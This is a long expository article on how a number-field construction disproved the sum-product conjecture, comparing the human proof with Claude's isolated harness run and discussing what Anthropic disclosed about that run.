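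The form of Claude's answer counts in its favour. If the instances had had access to OpenAI's paper, one would expect them to produce a version of its proof. The released proof instead reaches a weaker theorem through units, a route that OpenAI's model had tried and abandoned. Tao can easily imagine a history in which the Mythos construction came first, as a natural modification of Erdős's grid, and someone later strengthened it with class field towers. The run is therefore good evidence that Mythos could work out the mathematics once someone had chosen the problem, but much weaker evidence that it would have solved the problem in April, when it was one entry in a long list and almost everyone believed the conjecture. Alpöge's next test left the same doubt, because a disproof of the sum-product conjecture was already public when Claude produced its own.

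## The human disproof of the sum-product conjecture

Thomas Bloom, Will Sawin, Carl Schildkraut and Dmitrii Zhelezov wrote the disproof of the sum-product conjecture. Bloom and Sawin had helped simplify OpenAI's unit distance proof. The four write that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to revisit the idea of attacking the conjecture with number fields of large degree. An earlier version of their argument stayed close to the unit distance proof. It required fields in which small primes split, and it built sets from numbers divisible only by the factors of those primes. To their surprise, units worked just as well, so they could drop the split primes. The resulting construction is a high-dimensional version of one that Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley published in 2017.

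### A geometric progression times an interval

Balog and Wooley's sets have the form A = GP, the set of all products u·p with u from a short geometric progression G and p from an interval P of whole numbers. Take G = {1, 2, 4, ..., 2^(m−1)} and P = {N + 1, ..., 2N}. Doubling every element of P gives numbers from 2N + 2 to 4N, doubling again gives numbers from 4N + 4 to 8N, and so on. The m copies of P do not overlap, so A has exactly mN elements.

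Any product of two elements of A is a power of 2 times a product of two elements of P. Only 2m − 1 powers of 2 can occur, and P has at most about N²/2 products, so |AA| is at most about mN², which equals |A|²/m. The largest element of A is 2^m·N, so there are at most 2^(m+1)·N sums, which equals 2|A|²/m² when N = 2^m. For m = 10, the set has 10,240 elements, with at most about 10 million products and 2.1 million sums, whereas 10,240 unrelated numbers have 52 million of each.

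The product set is smaller than |A|² by a factor of m, which is roughly the logarithm of |A| to base 2. For a set of 10^10,000 elements this factor is about 33,000, but a power saving with c = 0.01 requires a factor of 10^100. Balog and Wooley's sets were good enough for their own target, a variant of the conjecture about additive energy (the number of solutions to a + b = c + d within a set).

A longer progression doesn't help. A power saving in the products would require m to be as large as some power of |A|. The elements of A would then run up to 2^m·N, which is so much larger than |A| that the bound on the number of sums becomes useless. Most sums would also be distinct, because in a typical pair one number would be so much larger than the other that their sum determines both. Lemley and Chew prove that for sets of this type in any fixed number field, if the product set has a power saving,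 then |A+A| approaches |A|²/2, the largest possible size.

### Units times a box of algebraic integers

Bloom and colleagues keep the form A = GP but take both factors from a totally real field of degree d, where every number has d real coordinates, one for each embedding. P now consists of the algebraic integers whose coordinates are all close to a large whole number X, say between 0.8X and 1.2X. G consists of the units whose coordinates all have absolute value between e^(−Y) and e^Y. In logarithmic coordinates, G is a box, so it has few products, like a geometric progression.

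Q(√2) is too small for a counterexample, but it shows how the sets behave. With X = 1,000 and Y = 1, P has about 56,600 elements and G has six: 1, 1 + √2, √2 − 1 and their negatives. The products up, with u in G and p in P, are all different (the golden-ratio lemma below explains why), so A has about 339,000 elements and about 58 billion pairs of elements. Multiplying two units from G gives only ten different units, so A has at most about 16 billion products. Multiplying by a unit from G enlarges a coordinate by a factor of at most about 2.41, so every sum of two elements of A has both coordinates between about −5,800 and 5,800. Fewer than 50 million algebraic integers lie in that square, so A has fewer than 50 million sums.

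The sumset is tiny here, but the product set falls short of the maximum by a factor of only |G|²/|GG| = 36/10 = 3.6, and increasing X does not improve this factor. In a field of high degree d, however, the units spread out in d − 1 independent directions, and each direction contributes its own factor.

To see this in general, let C stand for constants that do not depend on d, X or Y and may change from one bound to the next. In the fields with discriminant at most C^d that Martinet constructed, P has at least (X/C)^d elements and G has at least Y^(d−1)/C^d. Suppose for now that no two pairs (u, p) give the same product, so that |A| = |G|·|P|. The products of two units from G lie in the box with 2Y in place of Y, which has at most C^d·|G| elements. For products of two elements of P, the trivial bound |P|² is good enough. So

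|AA| ≤ |GG|·|PP| ≤ C^d·|G|·|P|² = C^d·|A|²/|G| ≤ C^d·|A|²/Y^(d−1).

Apart from the factor C^d, the saving is the number of units in G.

Every element of A has coordinates of size at most 2X·e^Y, so every sum is an algebraic integer with coordinates of size at most 4X·e^Y. Since any two algebraic integers differ by at least 1 in some coordinate, at most (C·X·e^Y)^d of them fit into such a box. Comparing this with |A|, which is at least (X/C)^d, gives

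|A+A| ≤ (C·e^Y)^d·|A|.

The proof fixes Y first, as a constant large enough that |AA| is at most |A|²/2^d, whatever X is. The factor (C·e^Y)^d then does not depend on X, while |A| grows like X^d, so a large enough constant X makes |A+A| much smaller than |A|² as well. Since |A| is at most (C·X·Y)^d and X and Y are constants, 2^d is at least a fixed positive power of |A|, which gives the power saving. Fixing any one of the d coordinates and replacing each element of A by that coordinate gives a set of real numbers with exactly as many sums and products.

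### Why the degree grows like log |A|

If X and Y are constant, the sets grow only when the degree d grows. Since |A| is exponential in d, d is proportional to log |A|.

If the degree d is fixed and Y grows, the saving is much smaller. The bound on sums then saves something only if X is about as large as e^Y, which makes |A| at least about e^(dY). So Y is at most about log |A|/d, and the saving in the products is at most about (log |A|/d)^(d−1). For any fixed d this is a power of log |A|, and for d = 2 it is the first power, as for Balog and Wooley's sets.

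If the degree d can also vary, the saving is about (log |A|/(C·d))^d. This is largest when d = log |A|/(e·C), where it equals e^d, a fixed power of |A|. So a degree proportional to log |A| is also the best choice for this construction.

For the same reason, the conjecture may still hold in number fields of bounded degree, as Bloom and colleagues point out. Lemley and Chew's theorem does not settle this even for sets of the form GP, because it does not cover sets taken from a sequence of different fields whose degrees stay bounded.

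### Collisions and the golden ratio

The bounds assumed that |A| = |G|·|P|. If many different pairs (u, p) gave the same product, A would be smaller than intended, and the saving relative to |A|² could disappear. A box P centred on zero would cause such collisions. For example, it would contain both 1 and 1 + √2, so the pairs (1 + √2, 1) and (1, 1 + √2) would give the same product. The construction therefore places P far from zero, near X.

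Suppose that u₁p₁ = u₂p₂, with u₁ and u₂ units in G and p₁ and p₂ in P. Then the unit u₁/u₂ equals p₂/p₁. All coordinates of p₁ and p₂ lie between 0.8X and 1.2X, so every coordinate of the quotient lies between 2/3 and 3/2. A collision between different units would therefore require a unit other than 1 with all its coordinates in this range.

No such unit exists. Let φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618 be the golden ratio, so that 1/φ = φ − 1 ≈ 0.618. The lemma is that if every coordinate of a unit u in a totally real field lies strictly between 1/φ and φ in absolute value, then u is 1 or −1.

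For the proof, let α = u² + 1/u² − 2 = (u − 1/u)². Since u and 1/u are algebraic integers, so is α. If t is a coordinate of u, the corresponding coordinate of α is (t − 1/t)². This is at least 0 because t is real, and less than 1 because |t − 1/t| reaches 1 only when |t| is φ or 1/φ. The norm of an algebraic integer, which is the product of all its coordinates, is always a whole number. If α were not 0, all its coordinates would lie strictly between 0 and 1, and so would its norm, which is impossible. Hence α = 0, so u² = 1 and u is 1 or −1.

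In a collision all coordinates of u₁/u₂ are positive, so u₁/u₂ cannot be −1. Hence u₁ = u₂ and p₁ = p₂. The argument works whenever the coordinates of P stay within about 23.6 per cent of X. The range in the lemma cannot be wider, since φ is a unit of Q(√5), with coordinates φ and −1/φ.

The proof also applies the lemma to the quotient of two units that differ by more than a sign, which shows that their logarithms are at least log φ ≈ 0.48 apart in some coordinate. G therefore has at most 10(5Y + 1)^(d−1) elements in every totally real field of degree d. The bound on |GG| above uses this estimate with 2Y in place of Y.

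OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro suggested the lemma to the authors. It replaced a more complicated theorem that Andrzej Schinzel had published in 1973, which also shows that a unit other than 1 cannot have all its coordinates very close to 1. The disproof did not depend on the suggestion, then, but it became shorter and easier to check. (Claude's proof excludes collisions in a different way.)

### A saving of 0.00000087

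Bloom and colleagues wrote the proof without explicit constants because these would hide the idea, and then sketched what the constants come to. Apart from a negligible term, they find

|AA| ≤ (419,531/Y)^d·|A|².

They take Y = 1,140,402, which is e times 419,531, and let X be e^1,140,402, rounded down. The product set is then smaller than |A|² by a factor of e^d, and the sumset by a larger factor. The set A itself has about e^(1,140,406·d) elements. Dividing the exponents gives 1/1,140,406, so

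max(|A+A|, |AA|) ≤ |A|^(2−0.00000087)

for arbitrarily large sets A. In decimal terms, A has roughly 10^(495,000·d) elements.

Most of the number 419,531 comes from the fields. The discriminant bound of 857.57^d also limits the regulator, and the number of units in G enters the estimate for products twice, so 857.57 appears squared, as about 735,000. The authors warn readers not to take the final figure too seriously. It is easy to improve, although they expect every argument of this kind to give a very small saving. On 28 May, *A Checked Improvement of the Numerical Constant in Section 5* (Althoefer 2026, written with GPT-5.5) obtained a better constant from the same sets. Claude's disproof, *A counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^{2−ε} sum–product bound over R*, has a saving of 0.00001, about eleven times as large.

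### Almost no extra sums, and other number systems

Increasing X while Y stays fixed makes the sumset smaller still in relation to A. For every ε between 0 and 1, Bloom and colleagues obtain arbitrarily large sets of real numbers with

|A+A| ≤ |A|^(1+ε) and |AA| ≤ |A|^(2−cε),

where c > 0 does not depend on ε. So a set can have almost as few sums as an arithmetic progression and still have a power saving in its products. Solymosi's 2009 inequality limits how far this can go. Up to negligible losses, |A+A|²·|AA| is at least |A|⁴, so a set with |A|^(1+ε) sums has at least |A|^(2−2ε) products. The largest possible saving therefore lies between cε and 2ε, and for sets with very few sums only the constant remains to be found.

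Erdős also made the stronger conjecture that, for every k, either the set of sums of k elements of A or the set of products of k elements has at least |A|^(k−ε) elements. This is badly wrong for large k. The authors find sets A for which both the sumset and the product set have at most |A|^(C·log k/log log k) elements, where the exponent grows more slowly than log k. They use the units alone, with A = G. Sums of k such units have coordinates of size at most k·e^Y, so there are at most (C·k·e^Y)^d of them, while |A| is about Y^d up to constants. Choosing Y close to log k gives the stated exponent. This argument fails for k = 2 because e^Y is always larger than Y², so the main construction also needs P. Earlier theorems imply that the exponent must be at least a small power of log k, and the authors think log k/log log k is probably the true growth rate.

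The construction also works in the p-adic numbers, a number system for each prime p in which two numbers are close when a high power of p divides their difference. If p splits completely in a number field, the p-adic numbers contain a copy of that field, and therefore of A. Bloom and colleagues use the Golod–Shafarevich criterion to find suitable totally real fields for every p, so the conjecture is false in all these systems.

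The construction extends easily to arithmetic modulo a prime. For every sufficiently large p, it gives a set of between p^c and p^(1/2) remainders modulo p with a power saving in both sums and products. The set comes from reducing A modulo one of the factors of p in the field. Different elements of A leave different remainders, since otherwise p would divide the norm of their difference. This norm is at most (4X·e^Y)^d, and d is chosen so that p is larger. Earlier work by Vu, Wood and Wood would have transferred the real counterexample only to sets that are very small compared with p. In certain fields of power series over a finite field, a separate argument with algebraic curves gives far better exponents, such as 1.906 when the finite field has 1,024 elements.

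Bloom and colleagues also used the boxes of units to refute a conjecture about the equation x₁ + ... + x_k = 1, where every x belongs to a multiplicative group of rank d (one with d independent generators). Number theorists had suggested that the number of solutions in which no subset of the terms sums to zero grows more slowly than exponentially in d. For large k, Bloom and colleagues found groups in which this number grows exponentially.

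### What the authors say about AI, and how others took the result

In a paragraph on the role of AI, the authors say they used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board in the early stages. They describe the final proof, with all its main ideas, as "almost entirely human-generated", except for the golden-ratio lemma, and say they wrote the whole paper themselves. The paragraph is precise about the lemma but gives no detail of the early conversations, so outsiders cannot judge whether those conversations influenced the direction of the search.

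OpenAI's unit distance proof probably mattered more than anything GPT-5.5 Pro contributed. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* repeats Bloom's remarks to New Scientist that the result surprised him because he had thought about the problem quite a bit. Once people know that something might be possible, he said, "you're willing to try a bit harder to actually get it to work". The tools had long been available. Apart from Martinet's fields, nearly all the number theory is in textbooks, and the authors remark that they needed far less of it than the unit distance proof did. Their success within a week fits Melanie Matchett Wood's view that experts had lacked a reason to look for such counterexamples. Bloom and Sawin had also just worked through a proof that showed which kind of field to try.

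Press coverage divided the credit similarly. Spektrum der Wissenschaft's *KI inspiriert Mathematiker* reported that human mathematicians, inspired by an AI's solution, had refuted the conjecture.

The computer scientist William Gasarch satirised the unusual division of labour in a post of 7 June, *Humans Solve Erdos Problem!!*, which reports the disproof in the breathless style of an AI announcement. He writes that the four authors used "a thought-to-be-obsolete tool called thinking", that an Abel Prize winner had not expected the day to come so soon, and that mathematics departments are planning workshops on "Human Alignment".

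The parody contains some real arguments. Gasarch asks whether the proof was human-generated or merely human-assisted, and believes the authors because people who had used AI would have bragged about it. That is weak evidence, since mathematicians can also gain credit by playing down a machine's help. The authors gave stronger evidence by volunteering which lemma came from GPT-5.5 Pro. Gasarch also suggests that such a success may stay rare, because the result was a counterexample and the necessary mathematics already existed. Gowers and Bloom had been less impressed by OpenAI's proof when they learned that it was a counterexample, and the parody shows that the same reservation applies to human proofs.

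More seriously, he writes that nobody would care whether a person had found a better cancer treatment, but "mathematics also values understanding", and he counts the readability of the human proof in its favour. He also predicts that people will use AI to clean up their work, as they now use graduate students. One commenter asked whether this would cut off the supply of new mathematicians. Neither the post nor the comments mention Claude, although Alpöge had reported its disproof four days earlier.

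## Claude's run on the sum-product conjecture: how it was set up and what was disclosed

Levent Alpöge announced Claude's disproof in a thread on X on 3 June 2026. Bloom and colleagues had submitted their paper on 27 May, and Schildkraut had presented it in a talk at Stanford the next day. Alpöge's thread and two documents he linked in it are nearly all the public evidence about the run.

According to Alpöge, Sawin consented to the test. Alpöge says he then gave the problem to Claude in the same software harness used for the unit distance test. He blocked internet access and withheld the human construction from the model. He waited until a proof had passed Claude's own refereeing, and a model later rewrote that proof.

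### Which weekend?

Alpöge uses the phrase "that same weekend" about the human authors' discovery, but it isn't clear which weekend he means. It cannot be 30–31 May, because their paper was already public by then. 23–24 May is the only weekend between OpenAI's announcement of the unit distance result, on Wednesday 20 May, and the submission of the human paper a week later.

But Sawin had seen OpenAI's proof before the announcement. According to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*, OpenAI's email reached him on a Friday night or Saturday morning, he spent the weekend thinking about it, and by Monday he had decided to write up an improvement. That weekend was 16–17 May at the latest. Bloom also studied the proof before its release, so two of the four authors could have begun work on sums and products that early. The later weekend seems more likely, since Gizmodo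 describes Sawin as busy with unit distances on the earlier one, but no available source confirms when the work began.

Which of the two weekends is correct matters little for judging Claude, because in either case people had a disproof before the paper appeared and Alpöge had a human construction to withhold.

### Could the answer have leaked?

A model can learn of a published proof by searching for it or from its training data. Alpöge's block on internet access addresses searching. Anthropic employees reported within days of 20 May that Claude Mythos could disprove the unit distance conjecture, so the version they used cannot have been trained on a paper submitted on 27 May. This applies to the sum-product run only if that run used the same version, and Anthropic has not said which version it used.

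Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, addressed the same worry by naming a dated April snapshot of OpenAI's model and switching off its tools and web search. Readers can confirm that the snapshot predates the human paper, but for Claude they have to rely on Alpöge's description, which nothing in the public record contradicts.

Huang also observes that Claude's proof uses the same basic construction as the human one, a set of units multiplied by a set of algebraic integers. GPT-5.5 Pro arrived at sets of the same form in several of Huang's runs, also without web access, so the similarity is less suspicious than it might look. Capable models seem to find this form once they look in fields of growing degree. Claude's proof also prevents collisions in a different way from the human proof, uses a different tower of fields and obtains a larger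 saving.

A subtler possibility is that someone put Claude's unit distance disproof, from only days earlier, into the prompt. That would have been a large hint, because the hard part of both disproofs was the idea of letting the degree grow. The released sum-product proof also starts from the same field as the unit distance proof, the one generated by the square root of 111,546,435. But this is weak evidence of a leak, because two independent attempts could easily choose that field. The number is the product of the odd primes up to 23, and stopping at 19 would not satisfy the version of the Golod–Shafarevich criterion that the proof uses.

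### The proof and the commentary

The two documents Alpöge linked are eight-page PDFs on Anthropic's website, with no date or named author. *A Counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^{2−ε} Sum–Product Bound over ℝ* is the disproof. The proof prevents collisions by using only algebraic integers that leave remainder 1 when divided by a large whole number, the device Alpöge describes in the thread. Huang cites this PDF as the Claude Mythos proof.

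The second document, *An unconditional chain, not asserted*, is a commentary by Claude Opus 4.8 on a different attempt, which avoids collisions by choosing the algebraic integers one at a time and discarding any that would clash with an earlier choice. Opus 4.8 was a separate model from Mythos, and its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 28 May, states that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. The commentary reorganises the solver's argument and labels its steps, but keeps the solver's tags, such as "sketch" and "unverified chain", and quotes the solver's conclusions.

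The first PDF contains the proof, but it may not contain the words Claude produced during the run. Alpöge mentions a later rewriting, and the PDF doesn't show whether its text dates from before or after that. The proof cites journal articles by volume and page, including for the theorem by the number theorist Stéphane Louboutin on which its estimate of the regulator depends. A model without internet access could have remembered these references, or the rewriting could have added them. The rewriting may also have closed gaps in the proof, so only the raw output would show how complete the argument was when Claude's referees passed it.

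### A correct disproof that the solver did not believe

The commentary describes an attempt in which a solver was asked to resolve the conjecture "with no hints" and without access to earlier work on the problem. It built sets from units and algebraic integers, as the human authors did, and showed that these sets would refute the conjecture if there were totally real fields of growing degree with bounded root discriminant and enough small units. It presented the existence of such fields as an open hypothesis.

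The number of small units depends on the field's regulator, and a classical formula bounds the regulator given a bound on the residue of the field's zeta function. The solver believed that the known bounds on this residue were roughly (log Δ)^(d−1), where Δ is the discriminant and d the degree. If so, the bound on the regulator would grow faster than C^d for every constant C, and the argument could not guarantee enough units.

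The solver then had a verifier try to refute each step. The verifier found two defects and repaired both. A constant in the size of the sets was too small by a factor of ten, and the hypothesis had to include the condition on the root discriminant. The verifier also compared the construction with known theorems, including Chang's work on sums and products in fields of bounded degree, and found no contradiction.

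But the verifier also noticed that the solver had misjudged the residue. The known bound is closer to (log Δ/d)^d. The solver used fields with root discriminant 913. For such a field of degree 100, log Δ is about 682, but log Δ/d is only about 6.8. The correct bound therefore stays below C^d for some constant C. Together with Martinet's fields, this made the open hypothesis a consequence of published theorems, so the solver's conditional result became an unconditional disproof of the sum-product conjecture.

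The verifier called this "fatal for the narrative, not a victory". It reasoned that because experts believed the conjecture, the argument most likely contained an undetected error. The solver agreed. In its final answer it declined to assert the result and listed places where the mistake might be, such as the selection of the algebraic integers, a misquoted residue bound or incompatible assumptions in the theorems it had combined. It recommended first checking the exact statement of the residue bound, then asking a number theorist to referee a version with all constants written out.

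The residue bound is correct. Louboutin's theorem has the form the verifier described, and the released disproof uses it for the same purpose. By the verifier's estimate, the rejected argument saved about 0.00002 in the exponent, roughly twice the saving in the released proof. The solver had the right construction and theorems but did not commit to the result because the conclusion was too surprising.

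Some of this caution was sensible. A short argument that overturns a fifty-year-old conjecture with standard tools usually contains a mistake, and a human expert would also have looked hard for one. Isolating the run protected the test from leakage, but it probably made Claude more cautious. Claude's main doubt was over the decisive question of what a theorem from around 2000 states, and without access to the literature it could rely only on memory.

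### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic has not released the prompt for the successful attempt, and its wording could have mattered a good deal. "Prove or disprove the conjecture" leaves the answer open, while "find a counterexample" reveals it. Huang also revealed the answer, by giving GPT-5.5 Pro the theorem that counterexamples exist and saying that mathematicians had accepted it. Huang argues that this hint is easy to remove, because one could run the agent once for a proof and once for a disproof, using about twice the computation. The attempt in which the prompt did not assert the result suggests that removing the hint would more than double the computation needed. A model that knows the result is accepted has no reason to discard a correct argument because it contradicts the consensus.

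The harness code and the instructions to the copies of Claude that act as referees are also missing. Huang noted in late July that the exact model and the agent were still not public, even though Anthropic had by then released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a "Mythos-class" model. Outsiders could therefore give the problem to a related model but could not repeat Alpöge's run.

Anthropic also has not said how many runs there were, how long they took, what they cost or how many succeeded. The commentary covers one attempt that did not claim a proof. Alpöge released no attempts that wrongly claimed one, and there is no count of such attempts. A success on the first run would be a very different result from a success on the hundredth, which someone would have had to find among many failures. A published success rate would also need to define success. The attempt that did not claim a proof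 counts as a failure if the task is to deliver one, but a mathematician reading it would have found nearly everything needed for a proof.

Anthropic disclosed more about a later result on the Riemann zeta function than about the sum-product run. It reported that Claude had coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half, that they ran 2,400 shell commands, and that the human's messages were mostly variants of "keep going". Anthropic could report comparable figures for the sum-product run in a single post.

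### How much of the work was autonomous?

Alpöge reported that Claude resolved the conjecture autonomously. The word covers several kinds of work, and the evidence differs from one to the next.

Alpöge chose the problem and, as with unit distances, already knew that a disproof existed. That knowledge could help even if Claude was not told. Someone who knows that a solution exists can keep a harness running, or restart it, after the first attempts fail, when they might reasonably give up on an open problem.

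It is harder to tell whether Claude concluded on its own that the conjecture was false. In the unasserted attempt it clearly did, because the solver would hardly have cited expert belief in the conjecture as a reason for doubt if its prompt had revealed the answer. The same holds for the released proof if every copy of Claude received the same problem statement. Alpöge's account of simply dropping the problem into the harness suggests this, but the public record doesn't confirm it. Selection could also have played a part. If some copies had produced plausible proofs that the conjecture was true, Alpöge would have known at once that they were wrong. Without a list of the runs, nobody can tell whether this happened.

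The mathematics appears to be Claude's own. Alpöge withheld the human construction, and neither document indicates that a person contributed a lemma or a correction. The unasserted attempt adds some support, because in it the model reached the same general construction by a different route and found and repaired its own mistakes. People built the harness, which told copies of the model to work separately and criticise one another but contained no number theory.

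Claude also did the checking that decided when the run was over. Many earlier successes of AI in mathematics depended on experts to sort a few good proofs from many bad ones. Here, Claude did this sorting inside the harness. How well this works in general is unknown. In the only public example, the verifier found the real defects and missed nothing important, but still advised against accepting a true theorem. There are no public examples of the opposite error, in which the referees pass a false proof. Alpöge was unusually well protected against that error because he knew independently that the theorem was true. With an open problem, he would have had to study any proof that passed before announcing it.

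A model also rewrote the proof, and Opus 4.8 wrote the commentary. The record does not show whether a person edited either text or how much the rewriting changed the proof.

Alpöge's claim that Claude worked autonomously is credible in the sense mathematicians would usually give the word, which is that no human gave mathematical help after the problem was posed. The evidence for this is largely his own report. The claim does not extend to finding the problem or recognising that it was a good time to attempt it.

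### Objections in the days after the announcement

Some people who responded to the announcement asked Anthropic to publish the harness. This was the most practical objection, since publication would have let others measure the success rate, vary the prompt and try the system on problems whose answers nobody at Anthropic knew. A company may have commercial reasons to keep such software private, but outsiders then have to treat Anthropic's account of the run as a report from an interested party. Without the harness, anyone with the background can still check the proof, but not how Claude produced it.

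Others suggested running the harness on thousands of open problems instead. Such a test would remove the benefit of hindsight that affects both of Alpöge's reruns. It would also produce a denominator, the number of problems attempted, which a single success lacks. The difficulty is that someone must judge the answers. If Claude's referees sometimes accept false proofs, thousands of runs would create a great deal of work for mathematicians, and if they often reject true ones for being surprising, the most interesting results might never reach a reader. (Anthropic later reported results on conjectures that were still open, which answer this objection better than any argument about the June run.)

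The remaining complaint, that the result was already known, is correct and rules out any claim that Claude was first. But Alpöge did not present the run as a race with the human authors. He said he wanted to give people an accurate sense of what current models can do. A recently solved problem is useful for this because the answer is certain, experts have just agreed that the problem was hard, and the solution is too recent for the model to have memorised.

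Calibration also requires knowing how often Claude succeeds. Alpöge's run established that Claude could disprove the sum-product conjecture under the conditions he described, which was news to many mathematicians in June. But one success could not show whether Claude would settle one famous problem in two or one in two hundred. Mark Chen of OpenAI made a different point in response to the announcement, comparing proving theorems to finding software vulnerabilities.

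## Claude's proof, step by step

The theorem in *A counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^{2−ε} sum–product bound over R* is that, for infinitely many n, there is a set A of n real numbers with

max(|A+A|, |AA|) < n^(2−0.00001).

Like the human authors, Claude builds these sets by multiplying units by algebraic integers in totally real fields of growing degree d. The document gives every constant explicitly, so a reader who accepts the classical theorems it cites can check the rest with a calculator.

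Nearly every quantity in the proof grows exponentially with d, so it is convenient to measure size by the natural logarithm divided by d. For example, a set of 5^d elements has a logarithm of log 5 ≈ 1.61 per degree. The disproof reduces to comparing a few of these numbers.

### A tower over Q(√111,546,435)

The starting point is the product of the first eight odd primes,

D = 3·5·7·11·13·17·19·23 = 111,546,435,

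and the field F₀ = Q(√D). Since D leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, the discriminant of F₀ is 4D, and nine primes ramify: 2 and the eight factors of D. The root discriminant is 2√D, about 21,123.1, which the proof rounds up to 21,124.

Claude needs enlargements of F₀ that add no ramification. Adjoining √5 gives one because the prime 5 already ramifies in F₀, just as passing from Q(√65) to Q(√5, √13) adds no ramification. By Gauss's genus theory, the nine ramified primes give eight independent quadratic steps of this kind. One of them adjoins i = √−1, which adds no ramification at any prime but makes the field non-real, so Claude can use only the other seven. Together they give the field generated by the square roots of 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, which has degree 256 and the same root discriminant as F₀. The seven steps correspond to seven independent elements of order 2 in the class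 group of F₀.

The Golod–Shafarevich criterion shows that such enlargements can go on forever. Let G be the symmetry group of the field generated by all totally real, unramified extensions of F₀ whose symmetry groups have power-of-2 size. The minimum number of generators of G, written g, equals the number of independent quadratic steps, so g is at least 7. For a real quadratic field, a bound of Shafarevich gives at most g + 2 relations, while a finite group of this kind must have more than g²/4. With g = 7, G has at most 9 relations, but a finite group would have at least 13, so G is infinite. The document states the test as g ≥ 2 + 2√3, or about 5.46, which is equivalent to g²/4 ≥ g + 2 for positive g.

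Lean's *The Golod–Shafarevich inequality* sketches why a finite group needs so many relations. The proof attaches to the group an algebra that splits into layers. The dimensions of the layers are at least the coefficients of the power series 1/(1 − gt + rt²), where r is the number of relations. For g = 7 and r = 9, these coefficients are 1, 7, 40, 217, 1,159 and so on, and they never reach zero. The algebra of a finite group has finite dimension, so it has only finitely many nonzero layers, and a group with these values of g and r therefore cannot be finite.

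Let F₁ be the largest totally real, unramified extension of F₀ whose symmetries commute and whose degree over F₀ is a power of 2. Let F₂ be the corresponding extension of F₁, and so on. Because G is infinite, the chain never stops. Every field in it is totally real, the degrees grow without limit, and the root discriminant stays at 2√D.

D is a convenient choice, but replacing its factor 23 with 2 gives a better one, because the root discriminant falls to about 6,229. Eight primes ramify in the resulting field, Q(√9,699,690), so at least six independent quadratic steps remain, still above the threshold.

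### Bounding the regulator

A bounded root discriminant makes the algebraic integers dense. The units also need to be plentiful, which requires a bound on the regulator R. For a totally real field of degree d with discriminant Δ and class number h, the analytic class number formula is

h·R = 2κ√Δ / 2^d.

Here κ is the average number of ideals of each norm, so about κN ideals have norm at most N. Number theorists define κ as the residue of the field's zeta function at 1. In Q(√2), h is 1, κ is about 0.623 and Δ is 8, so the formula gives R ≈ 0.881, which matches the correct value, log(1 + √2).

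The class number is at least 1, so R is at most the right-hand side, where only κ still needs a bound. By Louboutin's theorem, κ is at most (e·log Δ / (2(d − 1)))^(d−1). For Q(√2) this bound is 2.83, about four and a half times the true value of κ.

In the tower, log Δ is less than 9.96d. The factor √Δ therefore contributes at most 9.96/2 = 4.98 per degree. Louboutin's bound contributes log(e·9.96/2), about 2.61, and the 2^d in the denominator takes away 0.69. The total is just under 6.90, and the leftover constant factors multiply to less than 1. So

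R ≤ e^(6.90d),

or roughly 992^d.

The solver in *An unconditional chain, not asserted* could not confirm Louboutin's theorem, but the disproof doesn't need so sharp a bound. Any bound of the form C^d is enough, and the inequality R ≤ Δ, which Bloom and colleagues use, gives R ≤ e^(9.96d) in the same fields. The rest of the argument still works, using more units, though the saving shrinks to about 0.000001. A solver with the inequality R ≤ Δ could therefore have avoided relying on Louboutin's theorem.

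### The set of units and the set of integers

Let Θ = e^9, which is about 8,103, and let U be the set of units whose coordinates all have absolute value between e^(−Θ) and e^Θ. The largest coordinates have about 3,520 digits.

To count U, Claude uses the logarithms of the units, which form a lattice of dimension d − 1 in a space of dimension d. The standard counting theorem applies to lattices that fill the whole space, so the proof adds one more generator, the vector whose coordinates all equal 2Θ + 1. The basic cell of the enlarged lattice has volume (2Θ + 1)·d·R. By a theorem that J. G. van der Corput published in 1936, extending one of Minkowski's, a sufficiently large cube around the origin with sides of length 2Θ contains at least Θ^d lattice points divided by this volume. That gives

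|U| ≥ Θ^(d−1) / (3dR).

The extra generator adds no points to the count, because any point that involves it lies outside the cube. The coordinates of such a point add up to at least d(2Θ + 1) in absolute value, while those of a point in the cube add up to at most dΘ. So every lattice point in the cube comes from a unit.

The estimate is crude, but good enough in high degree. For Q(√2) and logarithms up to 10, it gives a lower bound of 1.9 units, while the true number is 46. With R at most e^(6.90d), the logarithm of |U| is at least (9 − 6.90)d = 2.10d, apart from a correction whose size per degree shrinks as d grows, so U has at least roughly 8^d elements.

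The second ingredient is a set X of algebraic integers. (In the human construction X was a number, the centre of the box.) Let B be the set of all algebraic integers whose coordinates are at most S = e^(3Θ+30) in absolute value, and let m be e^(2Θ), rounded up to a whole number, plus 2. Then

X = {1 + my : y in B}.

Every element of X is 1 plus m times an algebraic integer. X has as many elements as B, and the logarithm of that number, divided by the degree, is between 24,334 and 24,340.

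The counterexample is A = UX, the set of all products ux with u in U and x in X. As in the human proof, the first coordinates of its elements form the required set of real numbers, and all the counting can take place in the field.

### Sums stay in a box

Each coordinate of u is at most e^Θ in absolute value, and each coordinate of x at most 1 + mS. A sum of two elements of A is therefore an algebraic integer whose coordinates are at most M = 2e^Θ(1 + mS) in absolute value.

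Since two different algebraic integers differ by at least 1 in some coordinate, cubes with sides of length 1 centred on them in d-dimensional space don't overlap. The cubes around all algebraic integers with coordinates up to M fit into one large cube with sides of length 2M + 1, so there are at most (2M + 1)^d such integers. Hence

|A+A| ≤ (4e^Θ(1 + mS) + 1)^d.

The logarithm per degree is the sum of about 1.4 from the factor 4, Θ from the units, 2Θ from m, and 3Θ + 30 from S, which comes to about 48,650. This bound does not depend on the number of elements in A, so it helps to fit as many as possible into the box.

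### Products cost a factor of 5 per dimension

A product of two elements of A has the form (uu′)(xx′). For the number of possible values of xx′, the proof uses the trivial bound |X|². The product uu′ is a unit whose logarithms lie between −2Θ and 2Θ, so it remains to bound how many more units a box contains when its sides double.

Let Q be the cube with all coordinates between −Θ and Θ, and let 2Q be the cube with the same center and twice the width. We pick lattice points in 2Q one at a time and center a cube half as wide as Q on each, making sure that no two of these small cubes overlap. We stop when no further point fits. The small cubes all lie in a cube two and a half times as wide as Q, which is five times as wide as a small cube, so there are at most 5^d small cubes.

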